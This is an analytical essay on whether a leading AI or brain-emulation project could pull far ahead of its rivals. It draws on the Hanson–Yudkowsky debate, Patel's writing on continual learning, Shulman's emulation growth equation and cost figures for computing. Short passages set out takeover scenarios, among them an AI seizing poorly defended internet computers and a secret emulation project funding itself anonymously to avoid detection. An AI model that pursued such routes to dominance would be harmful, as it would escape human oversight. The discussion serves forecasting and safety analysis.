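Yudkowsky also pointed out, as Katja Grace later did, that most of the progress a project uses comes from outside it. A software company buys its chips from a firm such as Intel and its power from an electricity company, and its private tools don't improve either. If the company makes 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. If it made half of that progress itself, the speedup would be 25%. Yudkowsky thought a company with no realistic hope of outcompeting the rest of the world might as well sell its tools.

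Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to be different, because it could take over more and more of the mental work that UberTool would have to get from outside. Hanson asked why an AI would be so much more autonomous than a team with self-improving tools. In a 1999 essay, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in part, he had argued that people imagining the future tend to forget how much the parts of the economy depend on each other. Small isolated groups were becoming more capable, he argued, but groups that traded with the rest of the world were still far more capable.

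So a great deal depends on how much of its progress a project could make without outside help. An AI company that automated most of its software research might still need other firms' hardware, as Anthropic does.

### What lets the best competitor pull ahead

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest when several firms develop the next generation of a product. He later added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions.

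Some of these factors widen the gap. One is cumulative advantage, which means a firm that has won before finds it easier to win again, for instance because it has more money to spend. Another is lumpiness, which means a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. The leader also benefits if it can grab a valuable resource first and defend it easily, or if network effects draw customers to the most popular product, as in Arthur's model. Unequal starting resources, longer or more expensive development, and laws that stop competitors from sharing information can widen it further.

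To see why lumpiness matters, suppose two firms each have a 50% chance of getting any given choice right. If everything depends on one choice, there is a 50% chance that one firm succeeds and the other fails. If quality depends equally on a hundred choices, each firm will usually get between 40 and 60 right, and the better firm will be only slightly ahead. The thousands of small insights that Hanson describes would keep competitors close together, whereas a single brilliant insight into how to build an AI could separate them.

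Other factors narrow the gap. Information leaks let followers copy the best product, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. When firms buy parts from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. Antitrust law can stop a few firms from winning too much, and if there are many niches, firms may survive by serving different customers. Firms can also buy shares in one another, as Google has in Anthropic, so that they mind less if another firm wins.

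The car industry shows how close competitors can stay. According to a commenter on Overcoming Bias, car makers compare their new models with their competitors' and design them to be as similar as possible.

A first mover in a crowded field can be far ahead of most firms and still have a close rival, because more competitors tend to widen the leader's lead over the typical firm but narrow its lead over the second best. Suppose product quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of ten firms will be about 15 points better than the typical firm and 5 points better than the second best. With a hundred firms, those leads average about 25 points and less than 4 points.

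Hanson attached no numbers to his factors, so they don't yield a prediction. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and proposed several more. He thought competitors would vary more in quality if their designs were very different. He also proposed recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

His other additions included resources that only one party can hold. Any number of people can use a good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs out. Yudkowsky also expected competitors to share more information when their values were similar. He thought this was why Engelbart was more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than rival AI projects would be to cooperate.

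Hanson wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by recursivity. He did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with improving tools.

### Human brains or farming as the precedent

Yudkowsky thought that recursivity, differences in design and cumulative self-improvement explained why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their genetic material. Yet one improvement in the human line seems to have led to another until chimpanzees could no longer compete. Someone who looked only at evolution's usual slow pace would not have predicted this.

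Hanson attributed the human lead to a barrier to copying. Useful genes can't easily cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to acquire the innovations in human brains. Those innovations could spread only as humans spread. Within human societies, people can imitate and talk to one another, which limits the advantage of having an innovation first. Farming and industry therefore produced much smaller differences between winners and losers, even though Britain industrialised first. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then, partly because of shared standards.

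Information doesn't always leak. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that Google had not released its method of ranking web pages, and that nobody knew how the hedge fund manager James Simons invested. Another commenter replied that Google's patent already described the main idea, though many details remained secret. Simons may be a better real-life example of UberTool than Engelbart, since he kept his methods to himself and used them to make money. He became very rich, but he didn't take over other industries.

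Yudkowsky replied that AI would bring back something like the barrier between species, because a person can't install a better algorithm in their own brain. This would explain how AIs could leave humans behind, but not how one AI could leave all the others behind. Hanson asked him why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the rest.

Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single AI, programmed by hand rather than copied from a human brain, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

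Yudkowsky described three ways a technology might develop. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps their work secret. If progress is somewhat steeper, a project can pull ahead by compounding its gains, but only if competitors don't share what they know. If progress comes in sudden jumps, one further discovery could give a project the option to take over the world, even if everyone had shared their work until then. UberTool's secrecy would matter most in the second case.

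Yudkowsky thought that AI progress would include abrupt jumps. Hanson objected that people who merely expect a winner-take-all race may stop cooperating and so bring one about. Yudkowsky would need a very strong additional argument to show that AI was naturally far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. Part of his answer was that AIs with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned, so one AI's improvements would tend not to spread to others.

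## A project that absorbs existing knowledge faster than its rivals

A project with a fast-learning machine could start with what humanity already knows, whereas UberTool would have had to invent its advantages one tool at a time. Most of that knowledge is in books, manuals, recordings and computer code, and people could demonstrate much of the rest.

At 250 words a minute and eight hours a day, a person would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words. An AI system with enough computers could read them in weeks. If it could also use what it read, it would gain thousands of skills at roughly the same time. While a college has to train each accountant separately, the system would have to learn each skill only once, because the project could then copy it to every computer it owned.

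In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom treats the speed at which a system improves as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. Finding a better design might take decades, but centuries of human writing are already available to any system that can understand it. Bostrom calls this stock of writing a content overhang. An AI that reached human-level understanding before it had read much could improve very quickly just by reading, even if its makers had no ideas left for a better design.

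A content overhang could explain a sudden jump in ability, but not a lasting lead, because rivals can still learn from the same content. If the leader's AI reads the internet in January and a rival's reads it in July, the leader is ahead for six months, after which both systems know much the same things.

### Cyc and the argument over content

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether an AI system's ability comes mostly from its content (what it knows) or its architecture (the general design by which it learns and reasons). If it comes mostly from content, which many parties build up and trade, a single project will struggle to get far ahead. But a project that finds a better architecture might get far ahead of everyone else if that architecture can acquire content by itself.

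Hanson's example was Cyc, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's attempt to put common sense into a computer by hand. Lenat's staff entered facts as links between concepts. For example, from links recording that Bob works as an engineer and that engineers are people, the program could infer that Bob is a person. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AIs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. He hoped that once Cyc had enough, it could ask questions, read and learn for itself.

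Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint a 1993 passage in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content "the bottleneck or chokepoint" in achieving AI. Lenat and Guha changed Cyc's code only when it couldn't handle the facts they wanted to add. Hanson thought this approach was reasonable. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats if knowing a lot was as important as Lenat believed. He admitted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

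Yudkowsky thought almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string of letters, to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. In Cyc, a link between "Paris" and "France" would become a link between two meaningless strings. Hanson replied that the test was a bad measure of knowledge, because a person couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word with a random one.

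Yudkowsky then gave the example of a chimpanzee. Its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, and a trainer can teach it to hold up signs saying that Paris is the capital of France, but nobody can explain the fact to it. He wouldn't have feared Cyc even with a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good ability to start with.

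Hanson also doubted that anyone would find a single brilliant design for a mind. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised, yet nobody understands in depth why it works so well. Cities improve when people get many details right, and he expected the same of minds.

The two men debated in person in 2011. Yudkowsky argued that other animals had a head start of millions of years on humans and still lost to a better brain architecture. Hanson then imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains, living in a forest without any of the knowledge others had accumulated. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

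Hanson's view allows for one project pulling far ahead. Lenat believed that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. If he was right, a project with more content than its rivals would also absorb new content faster, and it could keep widening its lead.

### How language models fit the two views

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and nobody enters the facts by hand. The companies that build them have not needed Cyc's knowledge. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

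But the text came from people, which fits Hanson's belief that accumulated content matters. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind released in 2017, learned within a few days to play the board game Go better than any human, without studying a single human game. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of human expertise were worth little to a good learner. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly without much content.

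Go is also unusually easy to learn alone, since a program can practise against itself any number of times. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, began by imitating human players. The most general AI systems so far were first trained on a large fraction of everything people have written.

People who have since scored the debate disagree about who did better, partly because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson made very exact predictions. Much of the disagreement is about Yudkowsky's claim that AIs would struggle to share what they had learned. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concepts on first seeing an apple, and would then have to translate each other's thoughts. Hanson expected designs to converge as the technology matured, which would make sharing easier.

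The designs did converge. Most leading systems use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with images and sound as well as text. Sharing what finished models have learned is harder. Engineers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if both started from the same partly trained model. Hanson was right that methods would spread, but Yudkowsky may still be right that separately trained systems can't easily share their knowledge.

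The two sides also disagree about how much computing power AI needs. Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. The AI progress that followed used vastly more computing power. His defenders reply that better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing needed for a given result, and that today's huge training runs may be an inefficient way of finding a much smaller program. The answer affects how well a first mover could protect its lead, since it might keep an algorithm secret, but any rich company can buy computers.

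For now, several AI projects can absorb existing knowledge. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, counts fewer than five prominent AI minds, and he thinks they resemble one another because they learned from roughly the same data. Better training methods have spread too. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, Google and Anthropic quickly developed their own, according to *AI in 2025*. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released one that anyone could download.

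A general architecture did acquire content by itself, as Yudkowsky's side would suggest. But anyone who could afford the computers could use the architecture and most of the content, and no project got the benefit alone.

### Systems that learn on the job

Workers also know things that aren't in public text. A new employee has to learn how a particular company does things, and current AI models are bad at this because they mostly stop learning after release. They can use what someone tells them during a session and write notes for the next one, but their weights, the billions of numbers that hold what they learned in training, stay the same.

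Developers can update a model by retraining it on the old data plus the new. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, compares this to making a driver start again from the first lesson to learn parallel parking.

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes a saxophone teacher who sends a student away after she makes a mistake, then writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play. No student taught this way will learn to play well, because the skill has to build up in one person through practice. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts, and unlike his human editors, they didn't improve with feedback.

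Patel expected continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning after release, to make AI far more valuable because copies could combine what they learned in different jobs. If an accountant meets a rare tax problem once in ten years, 100,000 copies of an AI accountant would meet it 10,000 times a year. Once the system had pooled their experience, every copy would know how to handle it. In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the economy at once.

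A lead could compound. The company with the best AI would get the most customers, their work would teach the AI more, and the better AI would attract still more customers. Barr describes the same feedback loop for data, but this one would have a much richer source because the AI would learn from its own mistakes in real jobs.

### Patel's doubts about a runaway winner

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) nevertheless didn't expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market, because he thought the capability would arrive gradually. One company would release a version that partly worked, and others would try it out, learn how it worked, and soon have a slightly better one. He agreed that a sudden, complete solution could decide which company won.

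He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. Patel suggested that the benefit might follow a power law. If, say, learning rose with the number of copies to the power of 0.3, a leader with ten times as many copies as its rival would learn only twice as much.

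Patel's last reason was that earlier predictions of runaway leads had been wrong. People had expected such leads to come from the data that chatbot users provide and from synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training. Instead, competition got fiercer, and the top three companies changed places every month or so. Patel wasn't sure why, but he suggested that companies might be hiring one another's staff, hearing rumours or working out rivals' methods from their products.

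By August 2026, Patel thought continual learning would make a lead in AI more valuable (*8 Predictions*). A customer in 2026 could start a program with OpenAI's coding tool and finish it with Anthropic's. An AI that had spent months learning how one company worked would be harder to replace, because switching suppliers would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one. AI companies could then charge much more.

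This kind of lock-in doesn't require pooling what the AI learns from different customers. An AI that has learned one customer's business makes it harder for that customer to switch, but gives its maker no advantage in selling to anyone else. Patel notes that pooling may be technically harder than updating the AI for one customer, though he expects researchers to solve this eventually.

Pooled learning would also discourage secrecy. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from customers' work, a developer that delayed release this long would miss four months of learning, and a rival with a worse model could use the time to catch up. In that case, UberTool's secrecy would be a serious disadvantage.

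### What continual learning could do by 2026

The products that learned continually in 2026 did so in a very limited way. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes one, a feature in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day but learns the same thing from all of them. No product had yet learned different things for different users by updating its weights, because one session gives far too little data.

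Models learn much more efficiently within a session than during training, but what they learn there takes too much memory to store indefinitely for every session. For a version of Meta's language model Llama 3, Patel calculates that each token (a word or piece of a word) takes up about 35 million times as much memory during a session as it does in the trained weights.

Patel thought on-policy self-distillation was a promising way to move the lessons into the weights. The teacher is a model that has worked on a project for a week, and the student is the same model without that experience. The student attempts the work, and training adjusts its weights so that its predictions move towards the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give only one grade at the end. The method doesn't require an automatic test of whether the work was good, but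 it depends on the teacher having learned the right lessons during the week.

Another obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new damages what the system already knew. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in this claim, having co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, and it has not yet been demonstrated.

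### How much data a fast learner needs

Current models are fast learners only in that they can get through a vast amount of material. They learn much less than people do from the same amount. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and even 50 trillion is 250,000 times the person's total.

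Evolution might explain part of this gap, since millions of years of selection have shaped the brains people are born with. Patel replies that the human genome is only about three gigabytes, far too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights. Sight, hearing and touch might also explain part of it, but people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent.

Larger models get more from their data, but Patel doubts that size can close the gap. Under a standard formula for how models improve with size and data, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to do equally well. But that formula measures how well a model predicts the next word, which people would also do poorly. A small improvement in prediction could conceivably bring a much larger improvement in learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's general concern. He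 told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

This inefficiency matters little where data is plentiful. An AI can read every public computer program and then use what it learned in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training is worthwhile. It matters more for skills that an AI cannot practise inside a data centre. A thousand copies of an AI can attempt the same programming task in parallel, but they can't all test the same strategy for winning an election or a court case, and each attempt may take months. A project with ten times as many computers as its rivals would still have to wait for the results.

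The same problem appears in robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, yet AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't use one for complex, open-ended work.

The research organisation Forethought is more optimistic about fast progress. Its main argument in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) rests on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI software drive accelerating AI progress without needing more hardware. Such systems could invent a learning method at least as efficient as the human brain, and would then need only as much data about each job as a person does. Forethought thinks a project could gather this data in a few months.

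Forethought argues that a learning method invented in a data centre could work in a factory, because ways of learning transfer well to new tasks even though trained systems often don't. A program that has learned chess can't play Go, but the method that produced it can also produce a Go player. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it turned out to work for sound and images too.

Forethought expects a delay early on, which it calls a paradigm tax. AI systems understand today's methods well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use them. No such material will exist for a method that an AI has just invented, so the AI may be worse at using it. This would slow the leader, but it could also slow a rival that stole a description of the method.

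### When faster absorption gives a lasting lead

A project that absorbs knowledge faster than its rivals will keep its lead only if several conditions all hold. One is that its method stays secret, and some methods are much easier to hide than others. Reasoning models spread quickly because anybody could see from the product that letting a model think for longer worked. Customers can't see the exact settings of a training run or many small engineering tricks. Patel argues that if such tricks accounted for most progress, followers would find it harder to catch up than they do.

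The content also has to be private, because rivals can read the same internet and pay the same kinds of experts to write training examples. Records of what an AI did inside thousands of companies are harder for rivals to get. Companies may refuse to share them, and Patel expects AI firms to respond by offering discounts to those that agree or withholding the best models from those that don't. Even then, a customer that uses two suppliers is teaching both of their AIs.

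The leader's advantage also depends on rivals not being free to learn from its outputs. In distillation, a company trains its AI on the outputs of another company's AI so that it acquires the other AI's skills, without needing to know how the other AI learned them. Patel thinks this is the main reason freely downloadable models have stayed only months behind the best commercial ones. The leader could protect itself by selling finished work, such as tax returns, instead of letting customers query the AI directly, but it would lose customers who want to use the AI for something else.

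Finally, a project can widen its lead by thinking faster only if physical trials don't limit its progress. If it needs two growing seasons of crop trials, it will take two seasons however quickly it reads. Starting early still helps, since a rival that starts six months later will finish about six months later.

### A six-month lead at two copying speeds

Suppose a company's AI masters ten occupations a month, and its rival can do nothing comparable for the first six months. After those six months, the leader has 60 occupations to itself. It makes $1 billion a month from each occupation that only its AI can do, and nothing from an occupation once the rival's AI is equally good, as in the earlier contract-review example.

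If the rival can train on the leader's outputs, it might copy 30 occupations a month. The leader is still adding ten, so the gap shrinks by 20 a month and closes in three months. If the leader hides its outputs well, the rival might manage only 12 a month. The gap then shrinks by two a month and closes in two and a half years.

The leader makes about $270 billion from its lead in the first case and $1.08 trillion in the second, so the same six months are worth four times as much when copying is slow. Even so, the leader's earnings peak at an annual rate of $720 billion, or about 0.6% of world output in 2026.

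The result changes if the leader also pools what its copies learn. Suppose its pace starts at ten occupations a month and rises by 5% every month.

| Leader's pace | Rival copies per month | Largest lead in occupations | Rival catches up | Lead after three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 30 | 60 | after 9 months | 0 |
| Steady | 12 | 60 | after 36 months | 0 |
| Rising 5% a month | 30 | 68 | in the 11th month | 0 |
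| Rising 5% a month | 12 | no limit | never | 598 |

Pooling hardly helps against the fast copier, which catches up less than two months later than it would without pooling. It helps much more against the slow copier, because the leader is already adding more than 12 occupations a month before that rival starts. After three years, the leader has mastered 958 occupations and the slow copier 360. At $1 billion a month each, the 598 occupations that only the leader has mastered would bring in about $7.2 trillion a year, or 5.6% of world output in 2026.

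Three years of 5% monthly growth is a strong assumption, especially if the returns to pooling diminish as Patel expects. The example also assumes that the rival only ever copies individual skills. If the rival discovered how the leader's AI learns, it could pool its own experience, and it would speed up too.

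## The first brain emulations, and the price of computing when they are ready

The price of computing limits how many workers a first mover can run. In the example of the two copying speeds, which left out that price, the leader could run its AI in every occupation it had mastered. Brain emulation is the clearest case of the limit. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do that person's work. An emulated accountant would know accounting from the first day, so her owner would only have to decide how many copies to run.

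Nobody can emulate a brain yet. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) described it as far beyond abilities at the time and possibly not feasible even in theory.

In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) listed three things a brain emulation project would need: a scanner that can record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail; a model of each type of brain cell, to predict how the cell responds to signals and how its internal state changes; and a lot of fast computers. The project would fit the cell models to the scan and run the result, without having to understand how the brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

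### What copying would do to wages

In the 1994 article, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is offered the chance to be copied. She agrees as long as the copy can earn enough to live on and repay the loan for its computer. Lawyers who reason like this keep making copies until the pay for contract law falls close to the lowest wage any of them will accept. A few willing lawyers could push pay down this far across the whole profession, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

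A first mover would therefore be like Nordhaus's alchemist. It could earn a lawyer's fee from every copy only if it kept others from making copies and limited how many it made itself. Hanson suggested that the copies of one person might agree to limit their number to keep their price up. He also expected piracy to be a serious problem, because anyone who stole one emulated lawyer would have a fully trained worker and could make a million more.

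Hanson expected the labour market to take time to absorb emulations, because jobs differ and people learn most of a job from their co-workers. In his 2012 talk, he said that in the longer run an economy able to make workers in factories might double every month or week, compared with every 15 years today, while human wages fell to the cost of the competing machines.

### Hanson and Shulman on the first project to succeed

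In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson thought that once an attempt at brain emulation with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. He expected most to fail within a decade. When one succeeded, even with a very expensive emulation, the news would bring huge investment to its competitors. Hanson couldn't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

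The leader would then work mainly on making its emulation cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. It would start selling when the cost fell well below the wages of some profession. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and customers would need time to reorganise their work around it. In the meantime, another project might overtake the leader by being the first to sell emulations or the first to make them really cheap. Hanson concluded that the leader might make many trillions of dollars in profit, but would not take over the world unless there was a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

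Carl Shulman, who contributed a guest post to the debate, started from the same moment and reached a very different conclusion. Once an emulation costs less than a skilled worker, the project can run copies of its own best engineers more cheaply than it can hire people. The copies can think faster than humans, catch up on unfamiliar subjects and then multiply. From then on, computers limit the project's research and the supply of experts doesn't. Shulman described its progress with an equation:

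ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the project's knowledge, counted in researcher-years of work, and h is the amount of hardware it has. The function e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It rises as the project learns to make emulations more efficient.

Take a project with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and 100 units of hardware, each running 10 researchers. Its 1,000 researchers add 10% to its knowledge in a year. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, both double about every seven years. With 10,000 units of hardware, they double every 25 days.

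The result is less dramatic if efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge. The larger project still doubles its efficiency in about 10 weeks, compared with 20 years for the smaller one, but its next doubling takes 21 weeks and the one after that takes 42. The extra hardware makes progress a hundred times faster in both cases, but it doesn't produce runaway growth when returns diminish. Nobody knows how e would depend on knowledge in a real emulation.

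Shulman thought a government could give its project a large part of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at once. That is hard to reconcile with his starting point. If an emulation costs $50 an hour, running a million of them day and night would cost $438 billion a year, and ten million would cost $4.4 trillion. A project could run that many only if emulations had become much cheaper than human workers, or if the state seized an enormous amount of computing.

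Hanson objected that cheap emulations wouldn't give the leader cheap research, because the project would lose the rent it could have charged for any emulated engineer it kept in the laboratory. James Miller, another guest contributor, added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Both points are sound if the leader sells its emulations. But if the leader keeps them to itself, rivals can't hire those researchers at any price or use a loan to buy the design. Shulman, replying along these lines, thought the leader would be unwise to sell early because selling would risk its monopoly on the design.

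The leader would still need money for computers. Shulman suggested that it could sell music, books and computer games online without revealing who had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with server farms. He expected governments to take over any project they found out about.

They also disagreed about whether copies would stay united. Shulman thought thousands or millions of copies with the same aims would form a cartel more cohesive than any in history. Hanson doubted copies would cooperate so well, and pointed to twins who fight and political movements that split. Shulman answered that the project could regularly reset its copies to earlier saved states.

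### Which requirement is ready last

The price of the first working brain emulation depends on which of the three requirements is met last. If it is computing power, the project will start as soon as it can barely afford to run one emulation. If it is cell models, computing will have been getting cheaper while the project waited for them. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and the models arrive 20 years after a single emulation became affordable. The project can then run about 1,000 emulations for what one would have cost 20 years earlier.

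This is a computing overhang, in which far more affordable computing is already installed than a newly finished program needs to run. Researchers also use the term in other senses, as *Taboo “compute overhang”* notes. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, where the software is ready before the hardware to run it is cheap.

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined a popular argument that computers would cheaply match the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that human-level software would follow within another two decades. The weak step is from hardware to software. Sandberg wrote in a blog post about the paper, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine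 intelligence. Some insights have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year may not achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten years.

They concluded that AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. If the software is easy to write, AI arrives as soon as there is enough computing power, and the project has little left over to run more copies, so further growth has to wait for more hardware. If the software is hard to write, AI arrives late, when hardware is cheap and plentiful. Sandberg noted that a sudden arrival would bring strong first-mover advantages and tempt projects to neglect safety. He thought the same reasoning applied to brain emulations delayed by neuroscience.

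Sandberg later estimated how likely each of the three requirements was to be met last. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, each with its own date for every requirement and its own computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. Computing power came last in 56% of them, knowledge of brain cells in 35% and scanning in 8%. With older data on computer prices, knowledge of brain cells came last in 51% and computing power in 32%. Sandberg based the model largely on his own guesses, so it doesn't settle which requirement would be last.

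When computing was the last requirement to be met, $1 million bought at most one emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. The same amount could buy far more when scanning or neuroscience came last. The most typical results were below a thousand emulations, but the top quarter of results started at several billion and the top tenth at ten thousand trillion. Sandberg wasn't sure how plausible the most extreme results were.

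How much warning rivals get would also depend on whether emulation is waiting for computers or for a discovery in neuroscience. If it is waiting for computers, researchers can already emulate smaller animals, and anyone can see that humans are next. Miller imagined a project that spends $300 million renting computers for a thousand hours, just to prove that human emulation works. The emulation runs at a tenth of human speed and the project loses money, but everyone then knows that cheaper emulations are coming, years before they affect the economy. A discovery in neuroscience could instead come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress.

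If brain scanning were the last required technology to arrive, there might be only a few scanned brains when emulations became cheap. A first mover that owned the best scans could supply copies of a few people to much of the economy until one of the scan files leaked.

### One billion dollars at three prices

The table below is for a project that has $1 billion to spend on computing in a year and has just produced its first emulation, which works as well as a good human professional. Full-time work means 2,000 hours a year. The last two columns show how long it would take for an emulation to cost less than $10 an hour, when it would be worth using emulations for most office jobs in rich countries.

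| Cost of an hour | Hours bought | Full-time workers | Jobs worth entering at ordinary wages | Warning if the cost halves every two years | Warning if it falls tenfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 500 | A few star lawyers, surgeons and executives | 13 years | 2 years |
| $50 | 20 million | 10,000 | Jobs that pay over $100,000 a year | 4 to 5 years | 8 months |
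| 5 cents | 20 billion | 10 million | Almost any job that a person can do at a computer | None | None |

If an emulation costs $1,000 an hour to run and a human engineer costs $100, the project would do better to hire people, because the same budget buys ten times as many hours of work. The project can demonstrate its achievement and earn a little from the highest-paid work, but it can't use its emulations to speed up its own research. Rivals can see the cost falling and have years to catch up.

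At $50 an hour, emulations are worth using for highly paid work, and the project's research money buys twice as much work as it would with human engineers. This is roughly the situation Hanson described, in which emulations enter the best-paid professions first and other professions as emulations get cheaper.

At 5 cents an hour, $1 billion buys 20 billion hours of research, 2,000 times as much as it would buy from human engineers. If the project sold all those hours at $50 each, it would take in $1 trillion, or about 0.8% of world output in 2026. It would have to cut its prices to find that much work, so the real figure would be lower. Hanson's delays would still apply to sales, because cheap computing doesn't make regulators or customers move faster, but the project could start its own research at once.

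Supplying 20 billion hours in a year would take about 2.3 million emulations running day and night, and the computers to run them would have to exist already. If each emulation drew 500 watts, together they would need about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation needs far more energy than a human brain, so a price of 5 cents an hour would probably require computers that are much more efficient as well as cheaper.

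### When expensive computing helps the leader

Expensive computing gives rivals more warning, but it can also keep them from acting on that warning. A rival with the same program as the leader but only $10 million for computing could run five full-time workers at $1,000 an hour each, too few to compete much with anybody. At 5 cents an hour, it could run 100,000, enough to bring down prices in a whole profession. The leader has a hundred times as many workers in both cases, but it keeps its monopoly only when computing is expensive.

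Scarce computing also keeps prices high after the program has spread. If a lawyer's hour sells for $100 and an emulated one costs $50 to run, each emulated hour earns a $50 profit as long as there are too few computers to replace most human lawyers. A leader with 80% of the suitable computers would keep 80% of that profit, even if all its competitors had an identical program. RAND, a research organisation, simulated two rival economies and also found that scarce hardware can protect a leader.

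However, unless the leader owns those computers or has a long contract for them, their owner can raise the rent to take most of the $50.

Which effect dominates depends on how quickly the program spreads compared with the computers.

| | Program stays secret | Program spreads quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing is cheap and plentiful | Sudden shock, with large gains for the first mover | Sudden shock, with most gains going to customers |
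| Computing is expensive and scarce | Gradual shock, with gains for the first mover if it controls enough computers | Gradual shock, with gains for whoever owns the computers |

An overhang helps a first mover most if its lead lasts long enough to put its huge workforce to use. With a six-month lead and computing at 5 cents an hour, it could earn up to $500 billion at ordinary wages, but it would earn very little once a rival had the same program. If the program leaked within weeks, the leader would be better off with computing scarce, provided it had bought the computers first.

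### Where AI stood in 2026

Owners of AI models, like owners of brain emulations, have to consider how many they can afford to run. The price of doing a given task with AI models has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. To solve about 27% of the problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

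Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an hour of human-equivalent work that needs $1,000 of computing would cost $50 after 16 to 22 months, and 5 cents after four to six years. Rivals would have much less warning than if the price halved every two years, but they could still see the drop coming. The true trend may be slower, because small models trained by distillation do especially well on tests and seem less reliable elsewhere.

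Other estimates vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen very fast in tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It cites earlier work by Erol in which the cost of a solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

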